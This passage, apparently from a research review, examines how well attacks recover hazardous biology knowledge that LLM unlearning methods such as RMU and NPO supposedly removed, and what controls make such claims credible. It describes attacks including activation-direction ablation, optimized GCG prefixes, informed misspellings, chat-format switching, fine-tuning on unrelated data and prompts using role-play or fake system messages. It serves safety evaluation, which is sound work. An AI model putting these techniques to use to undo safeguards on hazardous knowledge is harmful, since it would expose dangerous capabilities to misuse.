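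The choice of training text therefore matters a great deal when interpreting a recovered score. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, includes tests of gradient ascent, NPO and a third method. In these tests, fine-tuning brought back some of the forgotten answers even when the text had little to do with them, and closely related text brought back more. Related text may be better at undoing suppression, or it may teach some of the answers. Recovery after training on unrelated text is easier to interpret because that text is unlikely to teach the answers.

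Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their models on just ten retain-set examples. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, closing 92%, 80% and 66% of the gap. Ten examples about other subjects can't teach much about hazardous biology. (Feng and colleagues cite a still more striking result, 62.4% for RMU after five retain-set examples, but in the original study those five examples came from the forget set.)

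Fine-tuning can also fail to recover knowledge that the model still has. Feng and colleagues found that relearning took fewer examples when the training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. An attacker who trains on plain text may recover little knowledge from a model that was unlearned with multiple-choice questions, and someone who didn't know how the model was unlearned could mistake this for robustness.

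### Can a prefix contain the answer key?

Feng and colleagues extended the objection to enhanced GCG. They estimated that the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions amount to

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

while a prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

So the prefix has room for the answers, and more room than this comparison suggests, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. With an ideal code, a prefix would need only about 370 bits to raise accuracy from 25% to 55%. Using the same prefix for every question therefore doesn't rule out that it encodes the answers, since a single answer key also covers every question.

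But the search also needs a source for the answers. Łucki and colleagues tuned their prefix on six test questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. The search also compared the RMU model with the original model, which could answer many of the other questions, but it only compared them on text about those six. It is hard to see how the prefix could have encoded the answers to hundreds of others.

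Feng and colleagues tried to show that an optimized prefix can inject knowledge into a model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix on the overfitted model using seven of the questions. When they gave the same prefix to the original model, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They attribute the rise to knowledge injected by the prefix.

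The result is surprising, but seven questions are little better than six as a source of answers. The prefix may instead have helped a small model use knowledge it already had, for instance by making it attend more to the options. To distinguish these explanations, one could optimize another prefix in the same way on the model without the extra training. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not have depended on the overfitted model's knowledge of the answers.

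The experiment does show that a prefix can raise the score of a model that never went through unlearning. Łucki and colleagues don't report the original Zephyr-7B's score with their prefix. If that model also improved by several points, some of the RMU model's 24-point rise would be a general benefit of the prefix.

### What the original model can pass on

Ablation also uses the original model as a reference, and it has the capacity to carry even more information from it. One direction for each of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers comes to 131,072 numbers, far more than an answer key would need. A better reason to think these numbers don't supply the answers is how the attacker obtains and uses them. Each direction is an average over thousands of tokens from questions outside the test, and the attacker doesn't search for a direction that makes the model answer correctly. Ablation then removes whatever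 lies along that direction and adds nothing. The average might still contain something about the general topic, but it is unlikely to contain which of four options is right for a particular question.

Two results described earlier support this. Directions estimated from cybersecurity questions recovered most of the lost biology score, and ablation worked on biology without the original model. Ablation without the original model also worked on cybersecurity, where directions found by contrast with Wikipedia text closed 64% of the gap for RMU and those found by contrast with MMLU questions closed 78%.

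Fine-tuning an unlearned model to match the original's activations is more open to the objection that the attack itself put the knowledge back, since the attacker changes many weights and copies a model that still has the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues reduced this risk in their attack on MCU by testing only on facts they had left out of the attack's training data.

### One attack, several scores

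Even if an attack adds no information, the result can depend on how researchers measure the model's answers. With the enhanced GCG prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked its written answers. The written score may be too low, because gibberish counts as wrong even if the model retains the relevant knowledge, but the 53.9% doesn't measure what an attacker could read in the model's output.

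They found a similar difference after fine-tuning. Instead of comparing letters, they gave the model only the question $q$ and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts $a_1, \dots, a_4$, averaged over the tokens in each:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i}\; \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log \Pr(a_i \mid q)$$

The fine-tuned models tended to return to the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, where NPO models did particularly badly. This may be because fine-tuning did more to restore the models' habit of choosing a letter than their ability to produce the answer.

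The choice of task can even change which unlearning method looks better. For the first 100 questions in each part of WMDP, Feng and colleagues searched for a short string that would make the model answer correctly, and compared the success rates for unlearned models with those for the original:

| What counts as success | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter is likelier than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
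| Correct letter is likelier than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Model writes out the correct answer | Lower | Higher |

NPO can't have added knowledge of biology, so something else must explain the higher success rate in the last row. The NPO model may have been easier to steer with a short string. If so, this test, like the soft token attack, partly measures the power of the search.

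Feng and colleagues propose that evaluations should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use it. They recommend that researchers limit and disclose how much information an attack could inject, and report leakage in several formats. A limit in bits would rule out soft tokens, but it is a crude measure for other attacks because it does not account for whether the attacker had any answers to inject.

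### Six unlearned versions of one model

An informal 2026 project applied several of these checks to six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different method to unlearn hazardous biology. Two of the methods were RMU and NPO. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know while preserving its other answers. The last two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a term meant to help unlearning persist through later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

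The project first tested whether the models were merely refusing to answer. It looked for a direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests and found a clean one only in the ILU-RMU model. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no biology knowledge, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. ILU-RMU therefore seems to suppress knowledge by some means other than refusal. The IDK-AP model had few refusals left to remove because it already complied with most harmful requests, although the original model had refused 98% of them.

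The project then ablated directions found by difference in means, as Arditi and Chughtai had done:

| Method | Gap recovered | WMDP-Bio after ablation (%) | WMDP-Bio before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 56.4 | 26.6 |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 57.9 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 57% | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 42.1 | 34.9 |

Ablating random directions, or a matched control direction, produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed about the same. GradDiff and NPO-ILU showed no confirmed recovery. Each reported score is the best of several attempts, which covered 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for every model except the two based on RMU. Picking the best of 16 inflates a score somewhat by chance, which matters most for IDK-AP's gain of seven points.

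NPO's 64% recovery is the highest in the table but probably the least meaningful, because the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

The last attack fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems that contains no lessons in biology:

| Method | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Gap recovered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | −3.3 |
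| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | −1.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | −6.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | +29.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | +2.4 |

The RMU result is strong evidence that the biology knowledge was still in the weights. Arithmetic problems could not have taught it, and a general improvement can't explain the recovered score, because the model's general ability fell slightly.

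GradDiff is different because that model had lost far more than biology. Its MMLU score before fine-tuning was 24.9%, which is chance level. Training on arithmetic raised MMLU to 54.7%, a slightly larger gain than on WMDP-Bio, so it probably repaired a general inability to answer multiple-choice questions. Arithmetic problems don't teach biology, so some knowledge of biology must have survived unlearning. But a model with ordinary knowledge of biology and no hazardous knowledge would also score above chance on WMDP-Bio, and how much of the 54.1% score reflects hazardous knowledge can't be determined from these figures.

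The project treated NPO-ILU's gain as a change in which answer letter the model ranked highest, not as real recovery, because the model's text was incoherent. The NPO model's text was also incoherent, so its gain should be doubted for the same reason.

To see what the recovered letters were worth, the project had the two RMU-based models explain their answers after ablation. It looked at questions where the chosen answer had changed, and for comparison at questions that the models had answered correctly all along:

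| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, answer changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, answer changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. Guessing explains part of the shortfall. If a model knows some answers and picks at random on the rest, a score of 53.9% means it knows about 39% of the answers, and more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Another part of the shortfall existed before the attack, since even answers that had never been lost had supporting reasoning only 60% to 63% of the time. In the original model, only about 7% of explanations were contradictory.

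Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each group had only about 30 answers. With 12 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The work has not been peer reviewed and covers one model of one size. Its figures are reason to be cautious about letter scores, but they are not reliable enough to use for correcting them.

### Controls for a claim of recovery

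A higher score has at least four explanations other than surviving knowledge, and each calls for a different control:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The attack supplied the answers | Run it on a model that never had the knowledge |
| Any similar disturbance would raise the score | Ablate random directions instead |
| The attack repaired general damage | Measure general ability before and after |
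| The attack only changed how the letters rank | Read the model's written answers |

Random directions and MMLU scores cost little, and the best ablation results on RMU already include them. Written answers take more work to judge. A model that never had the knowledge is usually the hardest control to get, but it answers the objection most directly. The evidence for survival is then the excess

$$\text{excess} = S_{\text{attack}}(\text{unlearned model}) - S_{\text{attack}}(\text{model that never learned it})$$

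where $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the score after the attack. If an attack raises an unlearned model to 55% and a never-taught model to 50%, only 5 points suggest that anything survived. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies this subtraction to image classifiers that have unlearned a category, with a warning that high recovery is not evidence of leftover knowledge if a retrained classifier recovers just as much. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the case for a retrained reference from the opposite direction, because a model can pass tests of its outputs while its activations still contain recoverable traces.

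Yang and Yeung (2026) show how to build such a control in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They trained small models on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and then made the control by repeating the training without the facts to forget. Rebuilding the control changed the loss on individual facts by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), so an excess smaller than this noise means little.

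They also found that the wording of the test matters. Some unlearned models looked adequate compared with the control on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, however, these models' loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats lower than the level for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

An easier substitute is a set of similar invented facts that the model was never taught. Yang and Yeung tested each unlearned model on both the forgotten facts and the never-taught ones, and measured how far its loss on each set had moved from that of the model before it was taught any invented facts. General damage should affect the loss on both sets alike, so a lower loss on the forgotten facts alone suggests that the model still knows them.

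The test needs enough never-taught facts. When four forgotten and four never-taught facts are ranked by loss, there are 70 possible arrangements of the two sets, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. That was too weak for Yang and Yeung, who were testing up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and the test rejected none of their 820 models. With 16 never-taught facts, there are 4,845 possible arrangements, and the test rejected 498.

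Someone testing biology unlearning could do something similar by teaching the model a few dozen harmless facts about imaginary microbes, adding half of them to the forget set, and comparing them after the attack with others the model was never taught. The main weakness is that facts learned in brief training may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in pretraining.

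## What designing a method-aware attack requires, and when it is worth the effort

Someone has to find an attack that recovers a score before a control can show what that score means. In the successful attacks on RMU and LUNAR, the attackers worked out what the method should change inside the model, checked that it had made that change, and then canceled it. Researchers who attack image classifiers had described much of this procedure by 2020, along with the mistakes that make it fail.

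### Thirteen defenses that had passed their own tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen image-classifier defenses that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted. Researchers already knew that a defense should be tested against attacks designed for it. The developers of almost all thirteen had tried to do this, but their attacks were too weak, often because they had reused an attack on an earlier defense without considering how to change it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own.

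One defense combined a classifier with a set of detectors, one for each label. The classifier chose a label, and the detector for that label could reject the image as suspicious, so an attacker had to fool both the classifier and that detector. The developers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised whichever wrong label's detector score was highest, even if the classifier had chosen a different label. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong label at a time, made the classifier choose it, and then raised the score of that label's detector. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

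An attacker's loss function is called consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The developers' loss was inconsistent because it could improve while the detector that mattered still rejected the image. GCG's usual objective has the same flaw against RMU, and the activation-matching loss in enhanced GCG has it to a lesser extent.

Several of the thirteen defenses also trained on simulated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with this training were less robust than the training alone, and warn that a model trained against a weak attack won't resist a stronger one. TAR's failure against slightly different fine-tuning runs fits that warning.

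### Predicting a trace and looking for it

An attacker starts from the unlearning method's loss and works out what measurable change it should leave in the model's weights, activations or outputs. For RMU, this is a shared direction in the activations, and for LUNAR, it is a nearly rank-one change to a matrix.

Reading a method's code can reveal weaknesses that its formula doesn't show. Łucki and colleagues read the code for Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), in which a separate detector screens each prompt and, if the topic is forbidden, adds noise to the input of an unchanged model. They found that one version of the detector judges tokens individually, which suggested an attack that puts spaces between the letters of important words so that no single token looks dangerous. They did not test this attack, and they don't count ECO as unlearning because the model's weights stay the same.

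Training data can leave a trace too. Zephyr-7B normally receives prompts in a chat format, with markers around each speaker's turn. Łucki and colleagues trained some early DPO models on prompts in only one format:

| Training prompts | WMDP-Bio in chat format (%) | WMDP-Bio in plain format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format only | 28.7 | 46.8 |
| Plain format only | 38.2 | 26.2 |

Anyone who guessed how the developers had trained the first model could have recovered about half of the lost score by leaving out the chat-format markers. Łucki and colleagues fixed this by using the chat format for half of the training examples.

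The next step is to confirm that the trace exists. Łucki and colleagues compared token activations in the RMU model and found that the shared direction was obvious after layer 7. In later layers the cosine similarities settled at around 0.3, so an attacker who looked only at the end of the network might have missed it. They also plotted activations on hazardous questions and on Wikipedia text along two principal components, and a straight line could almost separate the two groups. This is weaker evidence, because activations on biology questions and encyclopedia articles probably differ in the original model too.

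### Matching the attack to the trace

The attacker then looks for an intervention that cancels the trace and disturbs as little else as possible. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack that could work and adding to it only when it fails, because failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. Against RMU, ablation, which is a simple subtraction, recovered more than enhanced GCG with its half a dozen special features.

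Łucki and colleagues list what each of their attacks requires. The table below combines their list with the other attacks described so far:

| Method | Predicted trace | Matching attack | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Shared direction in activations on forbidden topics | Ablate each layer's direction | Activations; the original model and forget set help |
| RMU | A few weights that write the vector | Prune them | Weights; the forget set helps |
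| RMU | Topic words that trigger the vector | Search for a prefix | Weights and the original model for the search, then prompts |
| RMU | Topic words that trigger the vector | Misspell those words | Activations to find the words, then prompts |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Suppression tied to whole questions | Give part of a question | Prompts |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Some probability left on the answer | Sample many replies | Prompts, and a way to check answers |
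| Gradient ascent, NPO with a retain term | Very small weight changes | Round weights to 4 bits | Weights |
| DPO trained in one format | Refusals tied to that format | Switch formats | Prompts, with control over the format |
| LUNAR on one layer | Nearly rank-one change to one matrix | Ablate its main direction | Original weights, or activations for an estimate |
| MCU | Changes along minor directions | Fine-tune to match the original's activations | Weights and the original model |

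Only the attack on MCU recovered almost nothing when its developers tried it. The access an attack needs matters as much as the trace it exploits. Several of the RMU attacks work best with access to the original model, while the prompt attacks on gradient ascent and NPO need no inside access.

### Finding out why an attack failed

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing classifier defenses, advises researchers to ask why a defense stops an existing attack, and notes that many attacks fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. Tramèr and colleagues found such an error in one of their thirteen cases. The developers had run the same attack with two loss functions, which usually give success rates within a few points of each other. One succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the gap, checked the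 code, and found that the attack scaled its steps by the size of the gradient instead of using only its sign. Whenever the classifier was confident, the gradient was tiny and the attack hardly moved. They then reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% with a simple search between each original image and a confidently misclassified version of it.

Łucki and colleagues learned from failures in the same way. Rephrasing questions, translating them, putting malicious examples in the prompt and altering the chat format all did little against RMU. Odd spellings of important words helped a little, which suggested a vocabulary-based mechanism and led to the informed misspellings. They also learned with little effort, from the failure of prefilling, that standard GCG would fail.

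They also tried cutting a question into numbered pieces, shuffling them, and asking the model to put them in order and answer. This failed because Zephyr-7B wasn't capable enough for the task. An attacker who tried it only on the RMU model might have thought RMU caused the failure. Attackers can avoid this mistake by also running every disguised question through the original model or any similar model that hasn't undergone unlearning.

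At some point the attacker has to decide that the attack's remaining failures are due to the defense, not a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing accuracy to 11% on the defense with detectors. Doubling the number of search steps from 100 to 200 and using ten random starting points had together lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also saw no sign that the defense masked its gradients. Comparable checks for enhanced GCG would be to run several searches from different starting prefixes and plot the score against the number of steps.

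### Tuning on some questions and testing on others

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the developer has fully specified the defense. They compare the last such attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the developer then changes the defense to stop that attack, it is no longer a fair test, and someone has to design a new one.

The attacker can also overfit. Suppose someone tries 16 versions of an ablation attack that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and reports the best score. If the errors were independent, chance alone would raise that score by almost nine points on average with 100 questions, and by about 2.5 points with all 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio. Choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this bias. Łucki and colleagues used separate sets when they estimated ablation directions, but not when they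 searched for a prefix.

Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks on an image classifier and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. This makes sense when the attacker can see each success, but not on a multiple-choice test, where the model can answer correctly by chance. With four options, five attacks that made the model choose letters at random would produce at least one correct answer on 76% of the questions.

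### Does tailoring beat plain fine-tuning?

An attacker who has the weights can skip all of this and fine-tune the model. Łucki and colleagues trained each of their unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights in place and trains small matrices added to them. The results on WMDP-Bio for the smallest datasets, with the gap recovered in brackets, were:

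| Fine-tuning data | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |

These attacks took 30 and 15 updates, with three passes over the data and one example per update. MMLU scores rose by only about a point after the 15-update attack, so repairing general damage explains little of the recovery. Five forget-set examples also brought all three cybersecurity models to between 40.0% and 41.7% on WMDP-Cyber, where the original model scored 42.6%. Ablation did better than both kinds of fine-tuning only on RMU.

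In terms of knowledge recovered, tailoring the attack gained about two points on one method and did worse on the other two. But even the fine-tuning differed slightly between methods. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU model on ordinary documents, and the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions, the format used for their unlearning. Relearning tends to be faster in a matching format, so fine-tuning on ordinary documents might have recovered less from NPO and DPO.

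Ablation can still be better evidence than fine-tuning that a model retained hazardous knowledge, because it leaves the weights unchanged and is very unlikely to supply answers. Fine-tuning on five hazardous documents could teach the model something about the subject, and fine-tuning on ten multiple-choice questions could teach it to respond properly to that format again. Ablation also helps identify the flaw in the unlearning method. After seeing what their attacks exploited, Łucki and colleagues suggested that developers stop adding random vectors and instead make activations perpendicular to directions associated with harmful knowledge.

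### Many standard attacks at once

Instead of designing an attack for each method, an evaluator can run a varied collection of ready-made ones. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against eleven attacks. Five of these change only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, change the activations or weights by adding perturbations, pruning, or fine-tuning. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best attack of each kind:

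| Method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Gap recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |

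Fine-tuning was the most effective attack, and Che and colleagues report that it can undo leading methods within 16 steps. TAR resisted it, but the TAR model could barely write fluently: it scored 0.12 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. RR (representation rerouting, or circuit breaking), which is close to what Łucki and colleagues had recommended, had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before any attack, but lost nine tenths of its effect when attacked.

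These results are good evidence that standard attacks are enough to show that most current methods fail, but these attacks are less reliable for ranking methods. RMU looks the hardest to undo among the models that remained fluent, yet on Zephyr-7B it was the only one of three methods that a tailored attack undid completely. The comparison isn't exact because the two RMU models differ. However, in an informal project, fine-tuning another RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on arithmetic recovered 92% of the gap, so an attacker could probably recover more than the 57% in the table.

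The eleven attacks are also less varied than their number suggests. Che and colleagues found that three principal components account for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked across their models. An unlearning method that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones, so a twelfth attack of a familiar kind would add little information.

They propose that evaluators use fine-tuning even when a company keeps its weights private. In their tests, fine-tuning recovered more than the best prompt attacks did, so an evaluator could treat its success as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might recover. They tested only standard prompt attacks, but the estimate mostly holds for enhanced GCG, a tailored one. In the plain format, fine-tuning on five forget-set examples recovered more from each of Łucki and colleagues' models than enhanced GCG did. In the chat format,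 enhanced GCG did slightly better on NPO, at 49.4% to 47.6%.

### Relearning some facts to recover others

Fine-tuning is more convincing evidence that knowledge survived unlearning when the training data can't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker with neither the original model nor the full forget set. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned it on part of the forget set, leaving out every question and answer that mentioned one book, "Le Petit Sultan". When asked about that author's famous books, the unlearned model invented a title, but the fine-tuned model named "Le Petit Sultan". In a similar experiment with the Harry Potter novels, fine-tuning on passages that don't name Hermione Granger brought back her name.

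The attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. More relearning didn't always help, and in the TOFU experiment success fell after about 40 steps. Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on hazardous biology, using training text that GPT had written from public articles. They checked that this text didn't directly answer any test question. The attack worked without changes on models unlearned with several methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

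Łucki and colleagues summarize a finding from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024): for RMU and two other methods, fine-tuning on part of the unlearned material restored other parts that weren't directly related. If the facts used for fine-tuning give no clue to the restored ones, the restored ones must still have been in the weights. This standard attack therefore answers the main objection to fine-tuning, that it may teach the model the material again, almost as well as ablation does.

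An evaluator with the weights can show that a typical method hides knowledge by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on independent ones, so tailored attacks have a narrower role. They are worth the effort when the developer has trained the model to resist fine-tuning, when the attacker can't fine-tune, or when someone wants to know how the unlearning method works. RMU combined with MCU is an obvious candidate for a tailored attack.

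### Prompts that need no knowledge of the method

A more recent result suggests that even an attacker who can only send prompts doesn't need to tailor the attack to the unlearning method. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues used four methods to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two TOFU authors. A second language model then attacked each unlearned model with eight kinds of prompt, such as role-play, false claims of authority and fake system messages, and rewrote prompts that failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO and 75.3% against AltPO, which are both related to NPO, and 84.3% against RMU. The rate for the original model was 87.5%.

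These figures probably overstate how much the attacks recovered. One of the eight kinds of attack just asked the question and requested a full factual answer, and it succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Either unlearning had removed very little to begin with, or the judge counted many wrong answers as leaks. The threshold for success was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One question was about the jobs of an author's parents. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that named an architect and a journalist.

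Gupta and colleagues point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with a measure of word overlap (0.924), but this is limited reassurance because the wrong reply about the parents shares most of its words with the right one. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and found seven correct. There are also only 40 questions, so each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A model that had never learned about the two authors would provide a better baseline rate than the original model.

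The same questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. The study measured leaks by word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese if the reference answer was in English. So the study shows that good scores on the usual TOFU metrics don't guarantee forgetting, but it gives little reason to think generic prompts can replace attacks such as informed misspellings.

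### Cost, skill and automation

A tailored attack often takes little computation. Ablation requires no training, only enough runs of the models to average their activations. Che and colleagues found that tampering attacks took less computation than leading prompt attacks. The main requirement is an expert's time, and the results depend on who the expert is. LUNAR's developers recovered little with their own tailored attacks, while an outsider recovered every answer from a single-layer version.

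Researchers disagree about whether software can take over this work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate defenses comprehensively. AutoAttack, the best tool at the time, had covered four of the thirteen defenses they examined. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that searches for tailored attacks. Yao and colleagues broke existing attacks into reusable parts: search algorithms, loss functions, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. For each new defense, the tool first looks for a helpful change to the network, such as removing a layer. It then tries combinations of the other parts on a few images and tests the most promising on more. Across 24 defenses, it did much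 better than AutoAttack on ten, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more images that fooled the model, and about as well or slightly better on the rest. Yao and colleagues said the tool automated only part of the process, because inventing a new kind of attack still required a person, but language models can now do some of the reading and coding involved.

A similar tool for unlearning could search over layers, ways of estimating a direction, token positions and prompt formats. The project that tried 16 combinations on each of several Llama models was a small version of this search. Gupta and colleagues automated prompt writing, but their attacking model only reworded questions and had no information about how each method worked.

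For any fixed attack, someone can also build a defense that stops it without being robust, which Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem. For example, a developer could modify RMU to use a different random vector for each of 50 topics. A search for one direction per layer would then recover little, because no single direction would cover all the vectors. The method would look robust until someone examined the activations topic by topic.
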